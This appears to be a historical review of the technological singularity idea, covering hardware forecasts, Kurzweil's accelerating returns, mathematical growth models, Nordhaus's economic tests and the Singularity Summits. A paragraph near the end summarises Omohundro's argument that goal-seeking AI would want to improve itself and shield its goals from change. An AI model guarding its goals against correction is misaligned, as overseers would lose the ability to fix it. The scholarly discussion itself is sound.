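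Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, counted signals between neurons instead. He multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second at each synapse and 5 bits per signal, and rounded the result of 2.5 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. He treated this as an upper limit, since the brain seems to use large groups of neurons to do the same work, and took Moravec's figure as the lower limit. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. If computing power doubled every 12 to 18 months, supercomputers would reach the lower limit between 2004 and 2008 and the upper limit between 2015 and 2024.

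These hardware forecasts were good. In a postscript of October 2005, Bostrom reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, and the American supercomputer Summit passed 10¹⁷ in 2018. Moravec had argued that human-like machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s. Early in that decade, gaming graphics cards came close to 10¹⁴ operations per second for not much more than $1,000.

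In the 2005 postscript Bostrom also wrote that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred, although the hardware had passed Moravec's figure. In his original paper he had made a "wild guess" that by about 2012 neuroscientists would understand the brain's basic principles well enough to copy them. He was doubtful about backpropagation, a method of training a neural network by working backwards from its errors, because it coped badly with more than a few thousand artificial neurons. Developers now use it to train networks with billions of adjustable connections.

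Bostrom did better at explaining why AI had disappointed people before. He quoted Moravec's observation that as computing became cheaper from the 1960s to the 1980s, AI budgets shrank just as fast. Researchers went from $10 million machines to $10,000 workstations that still ran at about 1 MIPS, roughly the brainpower of an insect. On this view, the earlier failures were weak evidence of what people could do with faster machines. The later success of large neural networks supports him, even though it did not come from copying the brain.

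### Kurzweil's law and the Stanford symposium

The inventor Ray Kurzweil took these ideas to a much larger public. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* was a best-seller, and according to the magazine profile *Kurzweil's law* (2001) it revived a long-languishing debate about machine intelligence. The book also helped prompt the best-known university event of the period, a symposium called "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter held at Stanford on 1 April 2000. He brought together Kurzweil, Moravec, the computer scientist Bill Joy and more sceptical guests, among them John Holland, a pioneer of programs that improve through a kind of natural selection. Joy had just published an article in *Wired* calling on scientists to give up some research on robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology as too dangerous.

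Joy and Kurzweil agreed about what was possible but disagreed about what to do. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil recalled that organisers often paired them as pessimist and optimist, and that he usually ended up defending Joy. When a Nobel laureate on one panel said that self-replicating nanomachines were a hundred years away, Kurzweil replied that a hundred years of progress at the current rate would take only 25 years.

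According to Kurzweil's law, evolution, including the evolution of technology, speeds up because each stage provides better tools for the next. People also spend more on a technology as it becomes more useful, so the growth rate itself increases. Any one method, such as shrinking transistors, eventually reaches a limit, but Kurzweil expected a new method to take over each time. Computing had already moved from mechanical devices to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and then chips. He plotted the computing speed that $1,000 would buy for 49 machines built over the twentieth century. That speed had doubled every three years up to 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

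Kurzweil then applied the idea to progress as a whole. He estimated that its rate doubled every decade, so the twenty-first century would contain about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. The arithmetic works if one counts each decade at the rate reached by its end, since 20 + 40 + 80 and so on, up to 10,240 years in the tenth decade, comes to 20,460. However, there is no agreed way to measure a year of progress, as there is for calculations per second per dollar.

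Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second in each connection. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power in about 2023. This was too optimistic by a factor of ten or more, though he was right that computing would get vastly cheaper. He conceded that hardware was not enough, and hoped to obtain the software by scanning brains in fine detail. Like Hanson, he thought people could say meaningful things about life after the singularity.

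*The Singularity Is Near*, which the 2001 profile had announced for 2002, came out in 2005 and predicted the singularity for 2045. It opens with graphs of milestones in the history of life and technology, such as the first cells and the invention of printing. The gaps between milestones shrink towards the present. Some critics charged that Kurzweil had chosen his milestones to fit the curve, and in the book he tried to answer this charge by combining lists from fifteen sources.

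The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis had compiled the lists Kurzweil used. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) complained that Kurzweil had not checked the data, though he did not accuse Kurzweil of picking points to fit. All the data came from two of Modis's own articles, which used fourteen lists. Modis had received one list without dates and filled them in himself, and another consisted of his own guesses. Kurzweil reached fifteen "independent" sources by counting Modis's average of thirteen of these lists as another source.

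The charge of hand-picking is probably unfair, but the graphs are weak evidence anyway. People know much more about recent history than about the distant past, so even independent lists would be more crowded near the present. Kurzweil's graph also compares how long ago each milestone happened with the wait until the next one, and if both are in the past, the wait cannot be longer than the first milestone's age. An event fifty years ago, for example, can be followed by a wait of at most fifty years, so almost any list would appear to show acceleration.

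Modis also thought that all natural growth follows an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. Kurzweil expected a new S-curve to begin whenever an old one flattened. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, replied that such a series of curves follows a larger S-curve, which levels off too. He is surely right that nothing physical grows without limit, but his argument requires him to know where the limit is, and his estimates of limits could be badly wrong. He expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to rise from 18% of people to a ceiling of 33% within ten years, but well over half of people there are now online.

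### Why universities stayed away

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers wrote that the discussion since Good had taken place largely outside academia, for example in internet forums, popular books and the Singularity Institute's workshops. He thought this was a pity, and suspected that the speculative flavour of the discussion had put academics off. Individual academics had taken part all along, but no university had made the subject part of its work.

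One possible explanation is that the singularity belonged to no discipline. A referee would have needed to know about neurons, chip manufacturing, software and economic growth to judge the case properly. This probably made work on the singularity harder to publish, but it can't be the full explanation, because *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* was an obvious journal for part of the subject. It had published one of Modis's articles on milestones in 2002, and Modis reports that it asked five members of its editorial board to review Kurzweil's book.

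The effect of a lack of funders is harder to assess. Moravec wrote that nobody would devote a twenty-million-dollar supercomputer to making one artificial human "when millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". This helps explain why few people tried to build such a machine. But Hanson's objections and Bostrom's estimate needed no laboratory, and a salaried philosopher or economist could have written them up for a journal.

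The association with science fiction and enthusiasts probably did more harm. Vinge was a novelist, as were three of Hanson's thirteen commentators. Modis worked on the same subject in the 1990s but kept away from what he called a "cult" because he thought it sounded unscientific. He later found that the makers of the BBC science series *Horizon* considered even his own articles "too speculative". He gave up on Kurzweil's book at around page 150 and dismissed it as science fiction. This is one man's testimony, but it shows a researcher avoiding the singularity's supporters to protect his standing as a scientist.

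The way supporters presented the idea was also a problem. Hanson gathered capable people who wanted to discuss it, but after two weeks he still could not get them to agree on which claim they were discussing. Chalmers, by contrast, wrote out an argument with numbered premises that other philosophers could dispute one at a time. In *The Singularity* (Chalmers), his later reply to critics, he thanked the people who wrote 26 contributions to a symposium on the argument.

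## How was the singularity put into equations?

Hanson's commentators argued in words about whether a self-improving machine would run away or merely keep improving. Other writers put the same dispute into mathematics, and most of their models are variations on one equation:

dA/dt = kAʳ

Here *A* is the capability of AI systems, or the level of technology in general, and dA/dt is its rate of increase. The constant *k* scales that rate. The exponent *r* measures returns, meaning how much a higher *A* speeds up further progress. If *A* doubles, progress becomes twice as fast when *r* is 1, four times as fast when *r* is 2, and about 1.4 times as fast when *r* is one half. The table starts from *A* = 1, with *k* = 0.1 a year.

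| *r* | *A* after 5 years | After 9 years | After 9.9 years | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 1.90 | 1.99 | Same amount added every year |
| ½ | 1.56 | 2.10 | 2.24 | Keeps rising, by a shrinking percentage |
| 1 | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.69 | Same percentage every year (exponential) |
| 2 | 2.00 | 10 | 100 | Infinite at year 10 |

When *r* is 2, the first doubling takes 5 years, the second 2.5 and the third 1.25, so infinitely many doublings fit into 10 years. This is hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises so fast that the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. This happens whenever *r* is above 1. Starting from *A* = 1, the formula reaches infinity after 1/(k(r − 1)) years, which is 100 years when *r* is 1.1 and 1,000 years when *r* is 1.01. Hanson's self-improving engineer fits the same equation. If each 1% improvement also makes the next one come sooner, *r* is 2, and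 if the work gets harder at the same rate, *r* is 1.

The table also shows why data alone rarely settle the matter. After five years, the *r* = 2 curve is halfway to the time at which it becomes infinite, yet it is only a third higher than the straight line.

Hardly any of the modellers thought that something real would become infinite. In *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2010), Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, compared the models to the equations of gravity, where an infinite value marks the point at which the theory stops applying. He argued that we should judge a growth model by how well it fits before that point.

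### Machines that speed up their own designers

The earliest AI model in Sandberg's survey is Ray Solomonoff's. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, imagined that engineers had already built machines about as good as people at science and mathematics, and asked what would happen once these machines helped to make computers cheaper. He let *c* be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, and *x* the computing power that a dollar buys. Both equal 1 at the start. *R* is the rate of spending on machine researchers. He made two assumptions:

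- A given budget adds researchers faster as computing gets cheaper: dc/dt = Rx.
- The percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the number of researchers: d(ln x)/dt = ac.

Computing power per dollar was doubling about every four years, so Solomonoff set *a* to (ln 2)/4, or 0.173. The assumptions give dc/dt = a(c² − 1)/2 + R. Once *c* is large, the squared term dominates and the community grows as in the *r* = 2 case. If people spend enough to buy a second community in one year at the starting price (*R* = 1), the formula reaches infinity in about four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21 and a half. Cutting spending a hundredfold therefore makes the wait less than five times as long, because computing keeps getting cheaper.

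Solomonoff guessed that hardware to match one brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, enough to match the world's creative computer scientists, would have cost $100 billion then, but only $100 million after forty years of falling prices. Spending $10 million a year makes *R* 0.1, which gives the 11-year figure. He did not believe growth would become infinite, but he thought the community could grow at least a hundredfold in that time.

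The model's result depends on the second assumption, which implies that doubling the number of researchers always doubles the rate at which computing improves, with no duplicated work and no problems that get harder. Solomonoff admitted that each past improvement had needed a radically new technology, and that he had only "a faith based on performance of the past" for those not yet discovered. In an afterthought, he suggested that he might also have underestimated progress, since the parts of one large machine could share ideas far better than separate scientists can.

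The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord uses a simpler version of this model in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026), where AI researchers run on the hardware they are improving. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on. After *n* doublings, 4 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ) years have passed, which is 3.5 years after three doublings and 3.996 after ten. The infinite series adds up to four years.

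The singularity disappears if no doubling can take less than three months, because a factory has to make the new chips. The first four doublings still take 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 years, or 3.75 in total, but each later one takes three months. After four years, computers are 32 times as fast as at the start instead of infinitely fast, and after five years they are 512 times as fast. From then on their speed rises sixteenfold every year, which is very fast but still ordinary exponential growth.

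In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), Hans Moravec tested how far he could weaken such assumptions and still get an infinity. He began with the strong assumption that each unit added to the world's knowledge, *W*, multiplies computer speed, *V*, by a fixed factor, so V = eᵂ. If a constant number of people add to knowledge at a steady pace, *W* grows linearly and *V* exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers produce the knowledge, at a rate proportional to their speed, then dV/dt = V², which is the *r* = 2 case again. If people and computers both contribute, the curve looks like Moore's law for a long time and then rises abruptly to infinity.

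Moravec called V = eᵂ "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete instead of adding to it. But much weaker assumptions also produced a singularity. There was one when total computing power grew only as the square of knowledge, but not when the two grew in simple proportion. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003), he showed that any exponent above 1 was enough. He also tried dx/dt = x(1 + log x), which grows slightly faster than in proportion to *x*. The result was a double exponential, a curve whose exponent grows exponentially. It overtakes every ordinary exponential but is finite at every date.

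In a comment that Hanson quoted in a mailing-list message headed *Re: Hans Moravec*, Hal Finney objected that knowledge was unlikely to keep growing in proportion to total computing power. He expected diminishing returns, and losses from coordinating ever more computers and people. Moravec varied how much knowledge improves computers, but never relaxed the assumption Finney questioned, that twice the computing power produces twice the discoveries. If discoveries rose only with the square root of computing power, even Moravec's version in which computing power grows with the square of knowledge would give only exponential growth.

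Kurzweil's equations of 2001, which Sandberg set out, led to a double exponential by another route. In the simplest version, knowledge and computing speed each grow in proportion to the other, so both grow exponentially. Kurzweil then added his observation that people spend ever more on computing. If spending grows at a rate *g*, knowledge, *W*, follows dW/dt = c·eᵍᵗ·W. If *c* and *g* are both 0.1, *W* grows from 1 to 4.3 after nine years and 5.6 after ten, and it remains finite at all times. Sandberg pointed out that this result depends on spending rising on a fixed schedule, regardless of knowledge. If more knowledge also made people richer, and they spent some of the extra money on computers, the equations would again produce a singularity.

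Kurzweil, the best-known advocate of the technological singularity, thought a mathematical singularity unlikely. In a discussion with Vinge and Moravec, he argued that a network's value to each user rises only with the logarithm of the number of users, so the total value to *n* users is *n* log *n*. He also found it hard to explain how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

### Population, ideas and machine workers

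The same curve had appeared in demography decades earlier. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. The article fitted past world population to N = C/(T − t), where *C* is a constant and *T*, the date in the title, is when population becomes infinite. That date passed three weeks ago, with a little over eight billion people alive. According to Sandberg, population stopped following the hyperbola around 1970. Fitted to the three billion people of 1960, the curve gives 20 billion for November 2016, when the true figure was about 7.5 billion.

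In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer offered an explanation for the earlier fit. He assumed that people in the past always multiplied until they were back at subsistence, so population depended on technology. He also assumed that each person has the same small chance of inventing something useful, and that inventors build on existing technology, so technology grows at a percentage rate proportional to population. The growth rate of population is then proportional to population itself, which again makes *r* equal to 2. His data, which go back a million years, agreed with this. But his first assumption no longer holds in rich countries, where people have used higher incomes to live better rather than to have more children.

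The sociologist Andrey Korotayev wrote a similar pair of equations. In dN/dt = a(bT − N)N, the population *N* grows towards the largest number that technology *T* can support. In dT/dt = cNT, technology grows with both people and existing technology. Population follows the rising limit, and the result is again a hyperbola. Francis Heylighen, another cyberneticist, tried to reconcile this with the slowdown in population growth after 1970. He suggested that parents now have fewer children but invest more in each, so progress depends more on what people know than on their number. If he is right, technology should have kept accelerating after population growth slowed, but the productivity figures that William Nordhaus later collected for the United States show no sign of that.

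The economist Charles Jones proposed a model in 1995 that made explosive growth harder to obtain. As Ord describes it, the stock of ideas, *A*, grows at the rate dA/dt = δL^κ A^(1−β), where *L* is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent on *L*, written κ here to avoid confusion with the pace *k*, is at most 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work. β is above 0 because people find the easy ideas first. The exponent on *A* is therefore below 1, so with a fixed number of researchers, progress slows in percentage terms. Jones attributed steady growth to a continually rising number of researchers.

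Machines that do research change this calculation. If *A* measures how efficiently AI programs use computing power, then doubling *A* lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. *L* then rises in proportion to *A*, and the exponent on *A* becomes 1 + κ − β. Suppose κ is 0.8 and β is 0.5. With human researchers the exponent is 0.5, and with AI researchers it is 1.3, which is enough for a singularity. If β is 1 instead, the exponent with AI researchers is only 0.8, which is too low. A singularity therefore requires the extra researchers to outweigh the growing difficulty of new ideas, and Jones's equation does not show whether they do without measurements of both.

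Many growth economists were less willing to consider an exponent above 1. Sandberg cites Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen, who considered a model of knowledge plausible only if knowledge never became infinite in finite time. Sandberg replied that a simplified model that eventually fails may still fit the present and the near future. In the 2025 paper *The Economics of p(doom)*, economists similarly accept that infinite output is physically impossible but think that AI could still greatly accelerate growth.

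Hanson avoided the infinity differently, by fitting world output over the past two million years to a sequence of exponential modes, each with a constant growth rate. Output doubled every 224,000 years among hunters, every 909 years among farmers and every 6.3 years in the industrial era. A hyperbola fitted the data less well. If a new mode were faster than industry by a factor similar to those of the earlier transitions, the economy would double every nine to sixteen days. Hanson thought the change might come in the twenty-first century, if each mode lasts for a similar number of doublings. Huge jumps in growth have happened before, but the forecast is weak evidence about the date or size of the next one, because it relies on only two transitions and on very rough estimates of prehistoric output.

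Hanson's work on machine labour explains how economic growth could jump. In 1998 he modelled an economy in which computers at first complement workers, so cheaper computers raise the demand for skilled people. In his model, machines that can replace workers already exist but cost too much. Once their price falls below the human wage, companies switch to them, and wages fall along with the price of computers. Factories can build machine workers in days, whereas people take two decades to grow up, so output doubles in months instead of years. This growth requires machines that companies can copy cheaply, but does not require research to speed up. Whether people get richer depends on how much of the capital they own.

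In another paper of the same year, *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson asked what kind of technology could make the economy grow as fast as computing power, which had been doubling about every two years. Investment normally grows slowly because people prefer to spend money now. Very high returns would persuade them to save nearly everything, and growth would then depend on total wealth. He estimated that past trends in saving might lead to this around 2150, but only under rather finely tuned conditions.

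### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017; journal version, 2021), Nordhaus, a Yale economist who later won the Nobel Prize, looked for signs of an economic singularity in American data. He defined a singularity as growth of more than 20% a year. He objected to computer scientists who extended the trend in computing costs and assumed that the economy would follow. Consumers, he argued, "cannot eat the electronic output" of their phones, and production needs labour, energy and materials too.

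In his model, the outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily companies replace ordinary inputs with information capital, such as computers and software, as information capital gets cheaper. If the elasticity is below 1, ordinary inputs become a bottleneck, and even nearly free computing eventually makes no difference. If it is above 1, information capital comes to dominate production, and the whole economy improves at its rapid pace. In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and information technology improving by 10% a year, growth rose beyond the range of the chart after about 70 years. In the late stage, the equation has the same form as Kurzweil's, so growth accelerates without limit but output never becomes infinite.

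In Nordhaus's simulation, wage growth reaches 200% a year by year 80, while in Hanson's model wages fall. They differ because machines can fully replace workers in Hanson's model but not in Nordhaus's. In both models, nearly all income goes to the owners of capital.

He first checked whether consumers were moving their spending towards goods that were rapidly getting cheaper, using data on 89 kinds of consumption since 1929. They were not, and the effect on overall growth was a slight drag of about 0.1% a year. He then applied six tests to production:

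| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Close to 1, with no reliable difference | Ambiguous |
| Faster productivity growth | A peak in the 1950s, and about 1% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| A rising share of income for capital | Up almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital growing ever faster than output | A slow fall in capital relative to output since 1960 | Negative |
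| A rising share of information capital in all capital | A rise, mainly in intellectual property | Positive |
| Hidden productivity gains outside the IT industries | No broad acceleration | Negative |

In Nordhaus's simulation, acceleration became obvious when capital received about 80% of income. If capital's share kept rising at its recent rate, it would reach that level around 2100, give or take twenty years. Information capital would need more than a century to reach 80% of all capital. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near.

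The negative results were good evidence that no acceleration had started by 2014. The dates are much less reliable, because he got them by extending current trends, and the hypothesis he was testing is that those trends will steepen. In the *r* = 2 example, *A* rises from 1 to 2 in the first five years. A straight line through those two points reaches 10 in year 45, but the curve reaches it in year 9.

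Economists now update a similar scoreboard every month in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*. On 1 July 2026 they rated two of twelve indicators as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild and six as neutral, and saw "no decisive evidence" overall. The two strong indicators are capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, which resemble Nordhaus's two positive results. Both have kept rising without a sudden break, and output and productivity growth look normal. The Stanford team dropped Nordhaus's test of the ratio of capital to output, because very productive machines could make that ratio fall instead of rise. One of his three negative results may therefore not count against a singularity.

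Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (2026), looked instead at what companies expect. The five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital projects in 2025, and forecasters expected roughly twice that in 2026. The paper's model can explain this spending only if companies see a possible boom that would make the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive. That figure reflects the companies' expectations, which may be wrong.

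### S-curves and what the models have in common

Theodore Modis's argument that growth always levels off can be expressed by the logistic equation dA/dt = kA(1 − A/M), where *A* is the quantity that grows and *M* is its ceiling. While *A* is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. Growth is fastest when *A* is half of *M*, then slows toward zero as *A* approaches *M*. In 2002 Modis fitted such a curve to his milestones in the history of life and technology, and found that the present was about halfway up. On this view, a singularity is the moment when growth stops accelerating and begins to slow. Kurzweil saw continuing acceleration in the same milestones.

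Both men could fit their curves because the early part of an S-curve looks almost the same whatever its ceiling. If *A* starts at 1 and *k* = 0.1, as before, a ceiling of 100 gives an *A* of 2.42 after nine years, and a ceiling of 1,000 gives 2.46, the same as an exponential to two decimal places. S-curves can also combine into a much steeper curve. François Meyer and Jacques Vallée, whom Sandberg cites, argued in 1975 that the technology of power, speed and manufacturing had grown roughly hyperbolically for a long time, even though each single technology followed an S-curve. They expected the trend to end in some form of regulation or in a catastrophe. So even if Modis is right about the ceiling, growth could be explosive before reaching it.

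Sandberg trusted fits to historical milestones the least. They share the weaknesses of Kurzweil's graphs, and people who already believe in a singularity are more likely to try curves that contain one. The astronomer Gerald Hawkins, for instance, used five data points to derive a series of increasingly frequent leaps in human thought that converges on 2053. Sandberg thought studies of population and economic growth were better constrained by evidence, although population does not track technology directly.

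In all the formal models, small changes in returns produce very different futures. Sandberg concluded that even slightly increasing returns can lead to radical growth, and that growth would probably also become extremely rapid if people could cheaply copy minds, whether as AI or as simulated brains. Critics such as Finney and Modis disputed the conditions on which these conclusions depend. Sandberg also noticed that hardly anyone had modelled how an intelligence explosion would work. The equations had variables for researchers, ideas, computing power or output, but none of them described what makes one mind better than another at designing the next.

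### Ord and the length of a generation

That gap remained when Ord returned to the subject in August 2026. By then, AI systems were doing a growing share of AI research. His paper is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. Most recent papers on it start from Jones's equation and measure efficiency, so Ord says they describe an explosion of labour, not of intelligence. He credits Solomonoff and Moravec with making the same calculation much earlier, in little-known work.

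Ord first asks how long growth takes to reach infinity. If progress at level *A* has speed f(A), a small step dA takes dA/f(A) years, and adding up the steps gives the total time. For f(A) = 0.1A², starting from 1, the total is ten years. For f(A) = A log A, the total is infinite, although growth is faster than any exponential. This growth is Moravec's double exponential, and Ord found only afterwards that Kurzweil had defended the same formula. It could arise if each researcher's output rose with the logarithm of the number of colleagues. Ord admits that such cases fill only a narrow gap between exponential growth and a singularity.

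The gap widens once Ord drops the assumption that improvement is continuous. Developers have to design, train and test a system before it can help with the next one, and he calls the time for one such cycle the generation time. Suppose a generation always takes a year and each new system improves on the last by 0.1*A*². In year 10, when the smooth curve is infinite, *A* is only about 6. It reaches about 400 in year 14 and 16,000 in year 15. Growth is far faster than exponential, but *A* is finite in every year because it has gone through a finite number of finite improvements.

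Ord proves that a singularity occurs exactly when infinitely many generations fit into a finite time and *A* rises without limit over those generations. If the *n*th generation takes 1/*n* years, the generation times add up to infinity, so there is no singularity however much each system improves on the last. If it takes 1/*n*¹·⁰¹ years, the total is finite, and even improvements that shrink as 1/*n* are enough to produce one.

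Doubling time, the measure used in most earlier discussions, can hide this. It falls towards zero if each generation multiplies *A* by a larger factor than the last, even when every generation takes a year.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Replacing the machines that print computer chips takes decades, and improving a model's main training run takes months. An AI can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but he expects such quick gains to run out if the model stays the same. In the picture he prefers, progress starts at a human pace, accelerates as AI takes over the research, settles into much faster exponential growth when generations cannot get any shorter, and finally levels off as capability nears a ceiling.

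By the same analysis, an intelligence explosion is hard to recognise in advance. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) provides a statistical test of whether *r*, estimated from recent data, is above 1. Ord accepts a value above 1 as some evidence, but not as proof, because whether *A* reaches infinity depends on the whole future curve. The choice of *A* also matters, because some measures can go to infinity without an explosion. A system's average time between mistakes does so if the system stops making mistakes on a fixed set of tasks, even if it can do nothing else. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) adds chance to such models, so that they give a probability distribution for the date of an explosion.

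Since real growth would stop before infinity, the difference between a singularity and very fast growth may matter less in practice than in the mathematics. An *A* of 16,000 in year 15 would still be alarming. Ord warns that AI could be dangerous even if it only made research ten times as fast, which would produce a decade of progress each year without changing the shape of the curve.

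## How did computer scientists receive the idea?

Most of the computer scientists who discussed the singularity accepted that machines could one day match human intelligence. They doubted that runaway growth in machine intelligence would follow, and several objected to predicting a date for it. Computer scientists took the debate into their own journals, magazines and societies after Kurzweil published *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005.

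### The exchange in *Artificial Intelligence*

Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, criticised the book in *Artificial Intelligence*, one of the field's leading journals. His article, McDermott's *Kurzweil's argument for the success of AI* (2006), ran to seven pages. The AI researcher and entrepreneur Ben Goertzel replied in the same journal a year later. Proulx (2007), in a summary of that reply, lists the three objections that Goertzel answered:

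1. Kurzweil does not prove that a singularity is coming.
2. Even if engineers scanned a brain into a computer, they still would not understand human intelligence.
3. It is unrealistic to expect machines to increase their abilities without limit.

The first objection is a fair criticism of the tone of Kurzweil's book, but nobody can prove a forecast of this kind, and it is more useful to ask how likely it is. Goertzel partly agreed with McDermott. He thought Kurzweil was too sure of himself and wanted confidence intervals around the predicted dates.

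The second objection concerns Kurzweil's route to a singularity, which Goertzel summed up in four steps: researchers scan human brains, run the scans as working emulations, study the emulations, and use what they learn to build machines that can improve themselves. McDermott was right that copying a brain does not explain how it works. But a working copy would already be a machine with human-level intelligence, and researchers could pause it, change one part and run it again, which they cannot do with a living brain. His objection therefore counts against a quick move from emulating brains to building self-improving machines, but not against emulation itself. The third objection resembles Modis's argument from S-curves and, like it, depends on knowing where the limit is.

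In *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity*, Goertzel (2007) concluded that Kurzweil had worked out one plausible scenario very well, but criticised him for treating it as the forecast. Goertzel preferred scenario analysis, in which a group works out several possible futures and the conditions that lead to each. His own scenarios included steady progress, dead ends and several kinds of singularity, from a hostile machine like Skynet in the *Terminator* films to a "Singularity Steward" that works closely with human society.

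He also argued for the term artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI able to do most intellectual work that humans can do. The usual alternative, "strong AI", had a different meaning in John Searle's philosophy. "Human-level AI" was hard to define, and human minds might not be the smartest possible.

Goertzel proposed a route to AGI that did not require a brain scan. He wanted to put talking parrots into Second Life, an online virtual world, where thousands of human players would teach them to use language. He was right that general systems could arrive without brain emulation and could learn language from a great many people at once. They learned mostly from text that people had already written, so they did not need live teaching in a virtual world.

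John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name in the 1950s, had taken a position close to McDermott's on dates. Replying to Kurzweil in an online debate, McCarthy (2002) agreed that human-level AI would come and would revolutionise society, but he thought it needed fundamental new concepts, which might take five years or five hundred. He was also disappointed that Kurzweil made "cheerleading predictions" without working on the technical problems himself. Kurzweil was still invited to speak in July 2006 to the fellows of what is now the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main society of AI researchers. According to Chao and Aggarwal's notes, *AAAI Fellows' Symposium* (2006), he told them they could be confident that within a quarter of a century AI would be able to pass the Turing test, which asks a machine to pass for a person in written conversation.

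### The Singularity Summits

Two months earlier Kurzweil had given the keynote at the first Singularity Summit, a free event in Stanford University's Memorial Auditorium on 13 May 2006. Yudkowsky (2006) forwarded the press release to the Extropians' mailing list in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*. The release lists the host as Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program, a degree programme on language, information and intelligence for undergraduates and master's students. The co-sponsors included the Singularity Institute, Kurzweil's website, a student transhumanist group and Clarium Capital, the hedge fund of the PayPal founder Peter Thiel.

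People disagreed at the time about Stanford's role in the event. Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th* called the Singularity Institute "the principal driving force". Tyler Emerson, the institute's director, replied that this was only partly accurate, because the Symbolic Systems Program had organised the event and the institute was a co-sponsor. Yet Emerson and Thiel moderated the event, and MIRI's *Singularity Summit* later credited the institute, Kurzweil and Thiel with founding the conference. The university organised and hosted a public debate, and its spokesman, the programme's associate director Todd Davies, took no side. He said that some people worked to hasten the singularity while others thought it unlikely or dangerous.

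Few of the speakers built AI systems. Sebastian Thrun, the director of Stanford's AI laboratory, was an exception, and his team had just won a $2 million race for driverless cars. He spoke about how far such machines were from human-level skills. Hofstadter asked how likely it was that a network of "superminds" would eclipse people within a few decades. Bostrom spoke about existential risk, the risk that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose most of its potential, and about whether superintelligence would reduce it.

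The publicity used the word "singularity" in two senses, Kurzweil's in the press release and Vinge's in Upcoming's event listing, *Singularity Summit at Stanford*. One observer complained afterwards, in *Seminal singularity and AGI events* (2006), that people in the area worked in isolation and did not share a vocabulary. Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin, wrote in *The Singularity Summit and regulation of AI* (2006) that he wanted at least one speaker to argue for government regulation of intelligent machines. He suggested the sociologist James Hughes, who spoke the following year.

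From 2007 the summits were held off campus, first in San Francisco and San Jose and later alternating between the Bay Area and New York. By 2009 more than 800 people attended and a weekend ticket cost $498, according to Myers (2009) in *Machine Intelligence*. The series ended in 2012.

More computer scientists came to the summits as they grew, including Peter Norvig of Google and Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT. In 2008 Intel's chief technology officer, Justin Rattner, gave a talk called "Countdown to Singularity", and an attendee concluded in *The singularity will go mainstream* (2008) that nobody would be able to dismiss the idea as irrelevant any longer. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke in 2010, the year they co-founded the AI company DeepMind. The summits brought the idea to people who worked on AI, but speaking there did not imply support for it, and other researchers did not review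 the talks.

### A conference for general AI

Goertzel wanted a research meeting as well. A week after the Stanford summit, his AGI Research Institute held a workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, and in March 2008 the University of Memphis hosted the first AGI conference. The conference became annual, and Oxford hosted it in 2012. Unlike the summits, it published proceedings. Most contributors wrote about how to design or test general systems, which did not require them to take a view on the singularity.

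One paper from Memphis addressed Good's worry that a machine might not want to build its own replacement. In "The Basic AI Drives", the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that almost any system with a goal would have a reason to improve itself, since a better version would be more likely to achieve the goal. He argued that it would also have a reason to protect the goal from change. This makes a machine's willingness to improve itself more plausible, but doesn't show how much it could improve.

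### *IEEE Spectrum*, June 2008

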